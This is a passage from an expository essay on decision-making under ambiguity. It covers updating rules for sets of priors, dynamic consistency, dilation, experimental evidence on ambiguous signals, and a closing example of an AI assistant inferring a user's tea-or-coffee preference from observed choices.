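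Suppose an urn of 100 balls holds 60 black ones, and the agent's set includes, for each composition from 1 to 99 black balls, a prior that gives it probability 1. If the agent tolerates scores up to 1% worse than the best, it permanently keeps the priors for 55 to 65 black balls. A tolerance of 5% widens this range to 48 to 72, so the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities of black on the next draw stays at 0.24. The agent keeps the outermost priors despite overwhelming evidence against them. After 1,000 draws, the data are typically about four trillion times as probable with 60 black balls as with 48.

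Under Epstein and Schneider's test, the agent would have dropped those priors long before, because the evidence against them accumulates with every draw while the threshold stays fixed. Zimper and Ma's agent judges priors by the average evidence per draw, which does not grow. The agent's ambiguity also lasts only if it has priors that assign zero probability to the true composition. With finitely many compositions, any prior that assigns the true one positive probability converges to it, whether or not the agent is stubborn.

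In other cases, the fault lies in the set of priors and changing the rule does little. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* studies agents that mix one ordinary probability with a weight on complete ignorance. Let the weight be 1%, and let the ordinary probability treat a coin as fair. At first, the range for heads is 0.01 wide. Any particular sequence of ten tosses has an ordinary probability of 1/1,024, but the ignorant part allows that the sequence was certain. After ten tosses, the width is therefore

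$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99/1024}\approx 0.91$$

Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same width, because the priors that explain the tosses best can still disagree about everything that comes next.

### Comparing rules by what they earn

Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii rank updating rules by learning efficiency. They consider a maxmin agent that makes a choice after seeing many signals, and they calculate its worst-case expected payoff, evaluated before any signal arrives. The abstract of a talk by Iijima gives the main results. When all the signals come from one unknown structure, maximum-likelihood updating is most efficient, and full Bayesian updating is generically inefficient, sometimes highly so. When the structure can change from signal to signal, the most efficient rule is a maximum-likelihood rule that wrongly treats the environment as unchanging.

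Maximum likelihood did badly in the film example, which seems to contradict this, because the service used its freedom to give each user a different probability. If it treated all users as alike, it would compare only the probabilities 1/3, 3/5 and 1, and it would choose 1/3 after a third of users had liked the film. Similarly, an agent that treated its thermometers as equally precise would rely on the plain average. Treating the environment as simpler than it is removes the freedom to fit each observation separately, and in both cases the result agrees with Cheng's method.

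The minimax-regret rule of Che and colleagues, from February 2026, turns yes-or-no reports of unknown accuracy into a single belief, so it leaves no preference gap even when the reports are uninformative. For large samples, that belief depends on how many standard deviations the number of "yes" reports lies from an even split. With 5,050 "yes" reports out of 10,000, the belief in "yes" is about 0.68, and with 5,100 it is about 0.88.

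These beliefs are correct if an opponent picks the accuracy to cause the most regret. With 10,000 reports, that opponent makes the sources guess about 52% of the time and otherwise gives them an accuracy of 50.8%. When real sources have fixed quality, the rule can overreact to a few reports. A single "yes" from a source with 60% accuracy moves the belief to 0.75 instead of 0.6, but with enough reports the rule is always too cautious.

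After 5,050 "yes" answers, an agent using Cheng's test at the 95% level would keep both answers, because an accuracy near 50% fits either one. After 6,000, it would keep only "yes", and the minimax-regret agent would also be practically certain of "yes", whereas full Bayesian updating would retain the guessing theory and leave a gap of almost a half. The first two agents still treat weak evidence differently, because Cheng's agent withholds a preference until the data exclude one answer, while the minimax-regret agent has a definite degree of belief throughout.

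### Which gaps would another rule close?

A lasting gap comes from the updating rule if a different rule would close it while still keeping the true process in the set. By that standard, the gaps for the thermometers, the sources that might be guessing, and the coin ball at 65% come from full Bayesian updating. A gap comes from the environment if the agent's set contains processes that would produce the same data but rank the options differently, as with the coin ball at 55% and the filling of the next urn. An agent can close these gaps only by discarding a process that may be true. By Cheng's first theorem, doing so can lead it to choose worse than it would have without the data.

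Sorting the gaps this way requires looking at everything in the data, because an overall frequency can hide differences between draws. Suppose the coin ball is black, and the administrators add one, one and then three other black balls in a repeating cycle. About 53% of all draws are black, which is compatible with either colour. But every third draw comes up black 80% of the time, which would be impossible if the coin ball were white. Cheng suggests applying the method separately to groups of observations, such as odd and even draws, when the agent knows that the groups differ. The agent has to choose the groups before seeing the results. Otherwise it can always put the black draws in one group and the white draws in another, which amounts to fitting each observation separately.

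## Is it rational to remain ambiguous forever?

Some gaps survive every updating rule that keeps the true process in the agent's set. A Bayesian critic would say that a rational agent should never have had a set. If the agent doesn't know how an administrator fills an urn, it can put probabilities on the possible fillings, say 1/3 each on one, two and three black balls. Averaging over the fillings gives a single likelihood. Once the agent is sure that the coin ball is black, its probability of black on the next draw is 0.6, while the ambiguous agent's ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

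This is good advice when data can correct the prior, as with the thermometers of unknown precision. It helps much less with the source that may be misleading. The two people who received its reports each put a prior on its accuracy and ended with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.94 for A, and no further report can show that either prior is wrong.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, ask what it could mean for such a prior to be wrong. If probabilities are only degrees of belief, as de Finetti held, there is no true probability for the agent to get wrong, and so nothing to be cautious about. They prefer Émile Borel's view that the true probability of an event is the one on which the best-informed people agree. Caution then makes sense if someone better informed may act against the agent, but that is a problem for game theory. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), however,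 they grant that Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable.

So the critic can tell the agent to pick a number but can't justify 0.80 over 0.94. The defender of sets has a similar problem, with no evidence for including these two priors and not a third that leads to 0.97. Using a set still involves arbitrary choices, but under the unanimity rule fewer preferences depend on them.

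### A plan the agent will not carry out

Other objections concern agents that act in stages. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use an urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent follows the maxmin rule, with probabilities for red ranging from 1/4 to 5/12. Before betting on black or red, it will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow. A yellow ball pays 1 whichever bet it chooses.

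| Bet | Value before the report | Value after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with yellow also paying | 0.583 | 0.444 |
| Red, with yellow also paying | 0.667 | 0.429 |

Before the report, the agent plans to choose red, because 80 of the 120 balls are red or yellow and the bet carries no ambiguity. After the report "not yellow", red loses that advantage. The probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, the probability of red ranges from 3/7 to 5/9, and the agent chooses black. This is dynamic inconsistency, because the agent abandons its plan even though it foresaw everything that happened.

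An agent that doesn't foresee that its preference will change can lose money for certain. Suppose it can take the bet on black or yellow for free, or pay 0.01 to choose between black and red after the report. It pays, intending to choose red, and then chooses black. Whatever the ball's colour, it is 0.01 worse off than if it had taken the free bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example of this kind, and even defenders of ambiguity models agree that such behaviour is irrational.

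### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, remove the inconsistency by restricting the set of priors. They call a set rectangular if the agent can take the probabilities of the signals from one prior, take the probabilities after each signal from others, and always end up with a prior already in the set. In symbols, for any admissible $P$ and $Q_E$, the set must contain the prior

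$$R(\omega)=P(E)\,Q_E(\omega\mid E)\quad\text{for each signal } E \text{ and each outcome } \omega \text{ in } E$$

Given certain other axioms, a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Combining the worst-case beliefs after each signal with the worst-case beliefs about the signals then gives a single prior that is in the set and is the worst case for the whole plan.

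The set for the 120-ball urn is not rectangular. The probability of a "not yellow" report runs from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black after that report runs from 4/9 to 4/7. Making the set rectangular by combining these extremes allows the probability of black to range from 0.26 to 0.43, though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are black. With this larger set, the bet on black or yellow is still worth 0.583, but the bet on red or yellow falls to 0.571. The agent now plans to choose black and does so, which is consistent, but it no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's example was meant to justify.

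Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this cost and illustrate it with a similar urn. They answer that the set includes the agent's reasoning about its own later choices, so it is not simply a list of what the agent thinks possible. They add that in many settings people naturally describe their beliefs one step at a time, and any such description generates a rectangular set. The refilled urns, where the range for the next draw never closes, are an example. In the infinite version of the model, priors that allow the same finite sequences may allow different infinite ones, so the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not imply that they merge. Dynamic consistency is therefore compatible with permanent ambiguity.

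Rectangularity also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the agent were going to learn first whether the 120-ball urn had produced a black ball, its original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should apply whatever information arrives, not only when the information fits the theory.

### Beliefs that depend on the choice

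Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and change the updating rule. After learning "not yellow", their agent applies Bayes' rule only to priors that support its earlier plan. If yellow would have paid 1, the agent had planned to choose red, so it can keep probabilities of black from 4/9 to 1/2, and it still chooses red. If yellow would have paid nothing, it had planned to choose black, so it keeps probabilities of black from 1/2 to 4/7.

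A single probability of ½ for black would fit both plans unless the agent can also choose a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. With that hedge available, the probability of black must be at most 17/36 in the first case and at least 19/36 in the second. The agent has received the same report about the same urn in both cases, but its beliefs differ because of what a yellow ball would have paid.

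Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost fallacy. In their example, the agent can pay a fee to make yellow a winning colour. If the fee is low enough, the agent pays and later bets on red. If the fee is too high, it doesn't pay and later bets on black. But yellow has been ruled out by the time the agent bets, so the choice between black and red is the same whether or not it paid.

An agent with preference gaps needs neither remedy. Suppose the agent follows the unanimity rule, and two plans differ only in what the agent does after the report "not yellow". If one plan is better under every prior before the report, it is still better under every prior afterwards, because Bayes' rule divides the difference between the plans by the probability of the report, which cannot change the sign of the difference. In the 120-ball urn, this agent has no preference between black and red before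 or after the report. Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude Bewley's approach from their critique.

### Dilation

An agent's range of probabilities can also widen whichever signal arrives. This is called dilation, and the coin ball in the refilled urns was a mild case of it.

The standard case is more extreme. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and draws a ball from an urn of black and red balls in a completely unknown proportion. The agent's probability of black, *q*, can be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is independent of the ball under every prior. The agent then learns only whether the two match, where heads matches black and tails matches red. The probability of a match is ½ whatever *q* is, so

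$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12}=q,\qquad P(\text{heads}\mid\text{no match})=\frac{\tfrac12(1-q)}{\tfrac12}=1-q$$

Either report widens the probability of heads from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1, and it stays that wide if nobody ever reveals the ball.

For a Bayesian, free information can't do this kind of damage. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. For signals *s* and options *a*,

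$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb E[u(a)\mid s]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb E[u(a)]$$

because the agent can always ignore the signal and choose what it would have chosen anyway. A maxmin agent may be unable to ignore it. Offered a bet on heads or a sure 0.4, it takes the bet, worth 0.5. After either report the bet is worth 0 to it, so it takes the 0.4. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.1 not to hear the report.

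One defence is that the agent learns something important about the coin from the report. Once the agent knows that the coin and the ball match, a bet on heads is a bet on black. To keep its probability of heads at ½, it would have to adopt a probability of ½ for black, and it has no evidence for that. Joyce, whose strict view of evidence led to belief inertia, has defended dilation in roughly this way. Nothing odd happens to any individual prior either. Its probabilities of heads after the two reports are *q* and 1 − *q*, which average to ½.

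That explains why the beliefs widen, but the willingness to pay to avoid the report comes from the maxmin rule, which evaluates the bet as if the urn had no black balls after a match and no red balls after a mismatch. No single urn is the worst case for both. An agent following unanimity merely loses its preference for the bet over 0.4. If it treats its original plan as the status quo, as Bewley's inertia assumption allows, it keeps the bet and the report does it no harm. But if it settles preference gaps at random, it needs to remember its plans, because otherwise it may take 0.4 after either report, and it ranked always taking 0.4 below always taking the bet.

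### Two out of three

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), the published version of their working paper, Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude from such cases that Ellsberg's choices are not rational. They apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing it analysed. They think people should be embarrassed by these choices once they see that they lead to losing money for certain, refusing information or honouring sunk costs. They suggest that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that is sensible outside the laboratory, where whoever offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them.

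Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts the test and disputes the result. A theory can have only two of these three features in full:

- unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity
- consequentialism, meaning that choices depend only on what can still happen
- dynamic consistency

Epstein and Schneider restrict the first, and Hanany and Klibanoff drop the second. Siniscalchi drops the third and has the agent choose the best plan among those it will actually follow. He also rejects the term "information aversion", because the maxmin agent that pays not to hear whether the coin and the ball match is paying for commitment. If it could bind itself beforehand to take the bet on heads, it would have no reason to avoid the report, since information could then only add to the available plans.

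Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this reply. They argue that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a physical craving, whereas an agent creates its own model of uncertainty and can change that model if it dislikes the results. Siniscalchi answers that theorists should consider only preferences that have already survived such reflection. Anyone who then calls those preferences irrational is expressing a taste for dynamic consistency.

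Siniscalchi has his own misgivings about dropping consequentialism. In his example, an urn of 90 balls holds 30 black ones and at most 30 red ones, and the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. Under one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent then faces ambiguity between black and red if yellow would have paid nothing, but not if yellow would have paid 1. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity comes from a lack of information. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that existing models fail to make Ellsberg's choices rational. But he thinks rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, and that this aim can justify violating the usual consistency conditions.

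Al-Najjar and Weinstein have established that an agent with a complete ranking and Ellsberg's preferences must give up something that Bayesians have automatically. Siniscalchi has established that such an agent can choose what to give up and still act coherently. Neither result shows that an agent must have a single probability, and introspection seems unlikely to settle the matter, since the two sides are embarrassed by different things. Cheng's test of revision rules at least compares what agents earn. These arguments also have little to do with how long ambiguity lasts, since the reversal with the 120-ball urn can happen on the first day. Duration matters more for the Bayesian's original advice, because an arbitrary prior is a lasting fault only if data won't correct it.

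### Refusing to look

Ambiguity also affects how much evidence an agent collects. Even if enough data would close a gap, the agent may decide not to gather it.

In Epstein and Ji's *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2019), a maxmin agent with a rectangular set of priors studies an Ellsberg urn before betting. In their numerical example, the agent is sure that the fraction of red balls is either 3/8 or 5/8, but its probability for 5/8 is a range centred on ½. It can watch a noisy signal of the fraction at a cost of 0.01 per unit of time, and then bet on either colour from this urn or on a known urn, where a bet wins half the time.

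The agent samples if the range runs from 0.48 to 0.52, but if it runs from 0.475 to 0.525, the agent bets on the known urn without sampling. The cutoff is a width of 0.0488. Ambiguity makes the signal look less informative, because the agent fears that the next observation will go against whatever the evidence has favored so far. The agent also needs more evidence before it will bet on the ambiguous urn. Just below the cutoff, more ambiguity makes the agent sample for longer, while just above it the agent doesn't sample.

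The agent loses little by this refusal, because by Epstein and Ji's formula the option to learn is worth only about 0.006 even to a Bayesian who starts at ½. If sampling cost a hundredth as much, the agent would refuse only if its range was wider than about 0.03 to 0.97. As the cost approaches zero, the cutoff approaches the full range from 0 to 1. Epstein and Ji conclude that economists should qualify the presumption that ambiguity fades when agents can learn, but their result limits that presumption mainly where sampling is costly relative to the stakes.

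A second result is that an agent testing two hypotheses should stop and accept one of them if every Bayesian with a prior in the agent's set would stop and accept that same hypothesis. But the agent may be right to stop even if all of these Bayesians would keep sampling. Evaluating each prior separately can therefore overstate the value of more data.

### Searching too long and giving up too soon

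*Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2024) keeps full Bayesian updating and allows dynamic inconsistency. The agent foresees its later choices and takes them into account. It looks for proof that can arrive only if a hypothesis is true, as when a company tests whether a drug works.

Suppose that proof arrives at an average rate of one per month if the drug works, and that the payoff is 1 for the right final decision and 0 for the wrong one, minus 0.1 for each month of searching. A Bayesian who finds nothing gives up when the probability that the drug works falls to 0.1. That takes 0.8 months from a prior of 0.2, 2.2 months from 0.5, and 3.6 months from 0.8.

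Unlike any of these Bayesians, a maxmin company whose priors run from 0.2 to 0.8 gives up at random early in the search. Late in the search, it mainly fears abandoning a drug that works, so it acts on its highest probability and continues for the full 3.6 months. Early on, it mainly fears paying for a hopeless search, and it knows that it will later search for too long. It hedges by stopping at random, which makes its expected payoff the same whether or not the drug works. The stopping rate starts at about 0.27 per month, and Auster and colleagues' equations imply a chance of about 30% that the company abandons the drug within the first month and a half if no proof arrives.

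With a wider set of priors, the company would search longer if it got past the early stage, and its stopping time would vary more. If the set is wide enough, the expected search gets longer as the true chance that the drug works becomes small, whereas a Bayesian would search less.

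## How do people update on signals they find hard to interpret?

Theorists disagree about how a rational agent should respond to an ambiguous signal, and experimenters have studied how people do respond. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) uses early reports on COVID-19 as its example. A high rate of severe illness among confirmed cases could mean the virus was dangerous, or that doctors were testing only people who were already very ill. Experimenters can create the same kind of doubt in the laboratory with an urn whose contents the subject only partly knows.

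### Comparing valuations before and after a signal

A Bayesian's probability for an event before a signal arrives equals the average of the probabilities after each possible signal, weighted by how likely each signal is. If two signals are equally likely, the weights are equal. Epstein and Halevy use this property to build a test that needs no assumption about a subject's set of priors or updating rule. They ask subjects to value a bet before any signal and after each of two signals. They call a subject averse to signal ambiguity if the later values average less than the earlier one, and attracted to it if they average more.

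Their payoff urn holds ten balls, either nine red and one black or the reverse, with equal probability. Each subject chose a colour to bet on for a prize of 20 dollars. The subject then made a list of choices between this bet and bets with known odds. The point at which they switched gave the known chance of winning that they found as attractive as the bet on the urn.

Subjects learned only then of a second urn, the signal urn, which held the same balls as the payoff urn plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones. They valued the bet twice more, once supposing that a ball drawn from the signal urn was their own colour and once supposing it was the other colour. The control group knew that the signal urn had five extra balls of each colour, while the ambiguous group knew only that it had either none or 45 extra of each.

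| Extra balls of each colour | Chance of winning after a favourable draw | After an unfavourable draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (control) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 45 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

A subject who thinks 0 and 45 are equally likely should arrive at about 0.68 and 0.32, close to the control figures. The two groups therefore get about the same amount of information on average, but differ in how clear that information is.

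A maxmin agent that considers it possible for the urn to have either 0 or 45 extra balls of each colour would value the bet at 0.53 after a favourable draw and 0.18 after an unfavourable one. These values average 0.36, far below the initial 0.5. Maximum-likelihood updating gives the same values as full Bayesian updating here, because a favourable draw has a probability of ½ with either number of extra balls. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two rules.

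The Bayesian test can also separate other models. An agent with a single prior over the source's accuracy, as in Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz's model, passes it exactly. A maxmin agent with several priors but one likelihood, as in Marinacci's model, should look attracted to the signals. Suppose its priors put the probability of winning a bet between 0.3 and 0.7, and it sees a signal that is right 70% of the time. It values the bet at 0.30 before the signal, and at 0.50 after a favourable signal or 0.16 after an unfavourable one. Those two values average 0.33, which is more than 0.30. A maxmin agent shows aversion in this test only if it doubts what the signals mean.

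### How many people depart from Bayes' rule?

Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people in Toronto in 2018 and put 68 in the control group and 86 in the ambiguous group. They counted subjects as approximately Bayesian if the average of the two later values was within 2.5 percentage points of the first. The table gives the share of each group in each category, with the control group first.

| Subjects included | Approximately Bayesian | Averse | Attracted |
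|---|---|---|---|
| All 154 | 47% → 31% | 24% → 30% | 29% → 38% |
| 129, in the published analysis | 50% → 32% | 20% → 32% | 30% → 36% |
| 92, in the 2019 working paper | 64% → 40% | 14% → 27% | 23% → 33% |

The bottom row comes from the working paper's stricter filter. Epstein and Halevy (2019) dropped anyone who updated in what they considered the wrong direction, for instance by valuing the bet less after a favourable draw than before any draw. But someone who strongly dislikes unclear signals might do that. In the published version, they call the filter misguided and exclude only people who switched back and forth within a list or who valued the bet less after a favourable draw than after an unfavourable one.

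Ambiguous signals lower the share of Bayesians by 16 to 24 percentage points in all three samples. In the published analysis, aversion accounts for two-thirds of the increase in non-Bayesian behaviour, but among all 154 subjects, attraction grows slightly more than aversion. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ambiguous signals disturb updating, but much weaker evidence that they make people cautious.

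Careless answers could explain some of the disturbance. Epstein and Halevy reply that random errors cancel out, so the later values should still average close to the first. That holds for the group average, but the table shows how many individuals fall inside a narrow band, and extra errors push people out of the band on both sides. If the ambiguous version was harder to think about, both aversion and attraction would rise, as they did.

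Half of the control group in the published analysis also failed the Bayesian test, although their signals were not ambiguous. Those who failed had often undervalued the first bet, which was worth exactly 0.5 if they multiplied out the probabilities. In the control group, 21 of the 30 people who valued it at about 0.5 were approximately Bayesian, compared with 9 of the other 30. With ambiguous signals, the figures were 16 of 32 and 6 of 37. Earlier experiments had found that people who undervalue two-stage gambles also tend to dislike ambiguity, so Epstein and Halevy use the first valuation as an indirect measure of ambiguity aversion. The valuation may also reflect how comfortable someone is with probabilities.

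The method can also hide preference gaps, because subjects have to choose one of two bets on every line of a list. A person who put the probability of winning anywhere from 0.18 to 0.47 might have no preference on almost thirty lines, but would still have to switch somewhere, and the switching point would look like an ordinary valuation. If that person switched several times, the published analysis would leave them out. Ten of the 154 subjects did switch more than once, though confusion could also explain that.

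### Do people assume the worst?

Under maxmin, people should treat good news as unreliable and bad news as precise. Epstein and Halevy's subjects treated good news as unreliable but rarely treated bad news as precise. After an unfavourable ambiguous draw, the worst case is that the signal urn has no extra balls, which puts the chance of winning at 0.18. A maxmin agent whose set of priors includes even odds on 0 and 45 would value the bet at no more than 0.32. Of the 69 subjects in the published analysis, 64 gave a value more than 2.5 points above that. Most also valued the bet at less than the Bayesian benchmark after a favourable draw. They behaved as if the signal urn probably held a hundred balls and a single draw from it was weak evidence either way.

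Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, finds a similar pattern with sources whose accuracy may be either high or low. Suppose a source is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time, and the event it reports on has a prior probability of 0.5. A Bayesian treats the source as 70% accurate and raises the probability to 0.7 after good news or lowers it to 0.3 after bad. A maxmin agent who considers both accuracies possible ends at 0.5 or 0.1, and so reacts less than the Bayesian to good news and more to bad. Liang's subjects reacted less to uncertain sources than a Bayesian would, and they underreacted more to good news than to bad.

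Pessimism alone would make people overreact to bad news. Liang therefore combines it with insensitivity, where people who are unsure how accurate a signal is respond too weakly to differences in accuracy. The same pattern appears in stock prices, which respond less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no forecasting record, particularly when the forecasts are good news. This is some of the little evidence from outside the laboratory. It only partly fits Epstein and Schneider's account of news of uncertain quality, because their investors would treat bad news as highly informative.

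A more elaborate task comes closer to testing whether people hedge. In *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) had 119 students in Germany guess a number between 0 and 100 and paid them more for closer guesses. For each number, a computer sent one of three symbols. One meant that the number was below 50. The other two meant that it was at least 50, and each stood for one side of a known threshold within that range. The colour of a ball drawn from an urn determined which symbol stood for which side. The urn held 50 red and 50 blue balls for some subjects and an unknown mix for the rest.

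If the threshold is 96, either of those two symbols means that the number is between 50 and 96 or between 96 and 100, depending on the ball's colour. Someone who thinks both colours equally likely learns nothing from the choice of symbol and guesses 75. That guess is off by about 12 on average if the number is in the wide interval and by 23 if it is in the narrow one. A maxmin agent who considers every mix of colours possible guesses 83.9, where the average error is about 14 in both cases. If the threshold is 54, the maxmin guess falls to 66.1. The threshold should therefore change the guesses of people who are averse to ambiguity, while people who are neutral to it should still guess 75.

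Kellner and colleagues focused on the 48% of subjects who got at least four-fifths of some simpler updating tasks exactly right. They also corrected for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards any number mentioned. Among ambiguity-averse subjects facing the unknown urn, each extra point on the threshold then raised the guess by 0.126 points, compared with the roughly 0.4 that maxmin predicts. The threshold had no significant effect among ambiguity-neutral subjects.

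Kellner and colleagues take this as support for hedging, but the contrast between groups is weak. The estimate for ambiguity-averse subjects facing the known urn was 0.096, close to 0.126. The estimate for ambiguity-neutral subjects facing the unknown urn was 0.015, but with only 30 guesses and a standard error of 0.25, it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one maxmin predicts. Subjects who did badly in the simpler tasks also followed the threshold, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

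### Can a message lower the value of a bet?

Dilation predicts that some messages will make an ambiguity-averse person value a bet less, whatever the message says. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested this by giving subjects a bet with a 50% chance of winning and then a message about the result. A draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true. This setup has the same structure as the coin-and-ball example, so a maxmin agent who knows nothing about the urn should value the bet at nothing after either message. Someone who likes ambiguity should value it more than before.

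Ambiguity-seeking subjects raised their valuations substantially, as the theory predicts, but ambiguity-averse subjects did not change theirs. They may have decided they could not use the message and ignored it, which a maxmin agent with full Bayesian updating can't do.

Christopher Kops and Illia Pasichnichenko reported a conflicting result in 2020, which Kellner and colleagues summarise. Their subjects chose between two options, both of which came with a hard-to-interpret message. The message affected the payoff of only one option, and that option paid slightly more in every case, but subjects preferred the other one. When they could also choose whether to receive the message, they preferred not to.

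Kellner and colleagues suggest that people ignore only messages that were worthless from the start, which would reconcile their findings with Shishkin and Ortoleva's. Messages in the guessing task always revealed whether the number was above 50, so subjects had a reason to read them. This does not explain why people in Kops and Pasichnichenko's experiment gave up money to avoid a message they could have ignored. The results may differ because the experiments posed the choice differently. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that ambiguity affects people more when only some of their options are ambiguous. Shishkin and Ortoleva compared valuations of one bet with and without a message, whereas Kops and Pasichnichenko offered an option the message affected alongside one it did not.

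### Which theories do people keep?

Bid and ask prices can distinguish full Bayesian updating from maximum likelihood. As with Dow and Werlang's trader, the gap between a cautious trader's bid and ask prices for an asset reflects the width of the trader's set of probabilities. After one black ball from urn B, there would be a gap under full Bayesian updating but not under maximum likelihood.

Ngangoué (2021), in *Learning under ambiguity: An experiment in gradual information processing*, collected bid and ask prices for an asset with ambiguous payoffs as information arrived. Of the subjects, 54% gave quotes consistent with full Bayesian updating, 35% behaved like maximum-likelihood updaters, and about a tenth fitted neither. No single rule therefore describes everyone, and two people with the same priors and data may end up with preference gaps of very different widths.

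Some of the 54% might eventually discard theories. Over a handful of signals, Epstein and Schneider's threshold rule with a lenient threshold gives much the same beliefs as full Bayesian updating, so a subject in a short session could be following either.

Kellner and colleagues cite two other experiments that bear on the dispute over plans, one by Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort (2012) and one by Han Bleichrodt and others (2018). In both, consequentialism fit how people updated better than dynamic consistency did. People thus seem more like Siniscalchi's agents, who choose according to what can still happen, than like Hanany and Klibanoff's, who update so as to carry out their original plan.

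### What happens as the sample grows?

One ambiguous signal can open a gap, but only repeated observation can show whether it lasts. Several experimenters have let people draw samples from an ambiguous source and then measured how they choose, with very different results. Klingebiel and Zhu (2024), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, sort the earlier studies by how much sampling changed people's preferences for ambiguous options:

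- Gary Gigliotti and Barry Sopher (1996) and Eyal Ert and Stefan Trautmann (2014) found strong changes.
- Kutzner and colleagues (2017) found mild ones.
- Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2017) found none, and neither did Bricet (2018).

Klingebiel and Zhu blame inconsistent designs for much of the disagreement, along with difficult tasks and biased starting beliefs.

Nicholls, Romm and Zimper reported in 2015 that people kept violating Savage's sure-thing principle after a chance to learn about the urn. If ignorance of its contents were the only cause, the violations should have become rarer. This negative result led Zimper and Ma to conclude that ambiguity might survive learning and to design their stubborn updating rule. But the subjects may also have been choosing out of a lasting habit that had little to do with their beliefs about the urn.

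A more recent experiment separates the two explanations. In *Learning under ambiguity: An experimental investigation*, Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025) had subjects bet on an urn with an unknown proportion of winning chips and varied how many draws subjects saw before betting. They asked each subject for the probability of winning and, separately, for the known chance of winning that would be as good as the bet. Suppose someone puts the probability at 0.6 but considers the bet only as good as a known chance of 0.5. The difference of 0.1 measures that person's dislike of ambiguity. Errors in updating affect both figures, so they do not distort the difference.

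Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues found that people's attitudes to ambiguity moved towards neutrality as they learned, both in the raw answers and in a fitted model that separates beliefs from attitudes. In small samples, this shift affected choices about as much as people's departures from Bayes' rule did. The finding seems to be the best laboratory evidence so far that aversion to ambiguity fades with data. It also complicates the theory, since most models of learning hold attitudes fixed and let only beliefs change. If attitudes also become more neutral, people may start to act like single-prior Bayesians while their sets of priors are still wide.

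By Marinacci's theorem, ambiguity *should* fade when an urn has one unknown proportion. Epstein and Schneider's claim that some ambiguity is permanent concerns refilled urns, and the experiments on ambiguous signals are too short to test it. Epstein and Halevy asked each subject for three valuations. Kellner and colleagues told their subjects that the urn's contents might change at any time, but each subject made only nine guesses in the main task, in a session of about 45 minutes. There is a hint from outside the laboratory that ambiguity can persist. Pamela Giustinelli and Nicola Pavoni (2017), whom Epstein and Halevy cite, found that foreign-born students entering the Italian school system became *more* uncertain about the general curricula over time, even as they received information about them.

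A direct test would run Epstein and Schneider's thought experiment by showing people the same long record of draws from a fixed urn and from refilled ones, then having them bet on the next ball from either. The model predicts that people will prefer the fixed urn, and the preference should be large enough to detect easily. If it remained after several hundred draws, that would count against the idea that data alone removes ambiguity. It would not show that the preference would last, because ambiguity that fades slowly would produce the same result in an experiment lasting an afternoon.

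## Can observing people settle what they want?

Leila can have tea or coffee every morning, and she always picks tea. An AI assistant meant to serve the drink she likes better has watched her do this for years. She may prefer tea and choose well, or she may prefer coffee and always choose the drink she likes less. Under both explanations, she picks tea with probability 1, so watching another thousand mornings won't change the odds between them. The assistant is in the same position as the agent that watched draws from urn B while betting on urn C.

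Suppose the assistant counts serving the right drink as 1 and the wrong one as 0, and its probabilities that Leila likes tea range from 0.4 to 0.9. The expected utility of serving tea minus that of serving coffee then ranges from −0.2 to 0.8, so under the unanimity rule the assistant has no preference and never will. If its probabilities ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, it would serve tea from the start, even though it could never find out whether she likes it. The gap in the first case concerns tastes, but it is belief-based because what Leila likes is a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't know.

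### The part of a prior that data cannot revise

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, divide a prior into two parts. Let φ stand for whatever fixes the probabilities of the data, here what Leila does each morning. Let θ stand for the whole truth, including why she does it. The values of θ that share the same φ form the identified set. The posterior probability that θ lies in a set *A* is

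$$P(\theta\in A\mid \text{data})=\int P(\theta\in A\mid\varphi)\,dP(\varphi\mid\text{data})$$

The data affect only the beliefs about φ. As these beliefs concentrate on the true value, the posterior for θ converges to $P(\theta\in A\mid\varphi)$, which the prior set before any data arrived. Giacomini and Kitagawa call the prior over φ revisable and the prior over θ given φ unrevisable.

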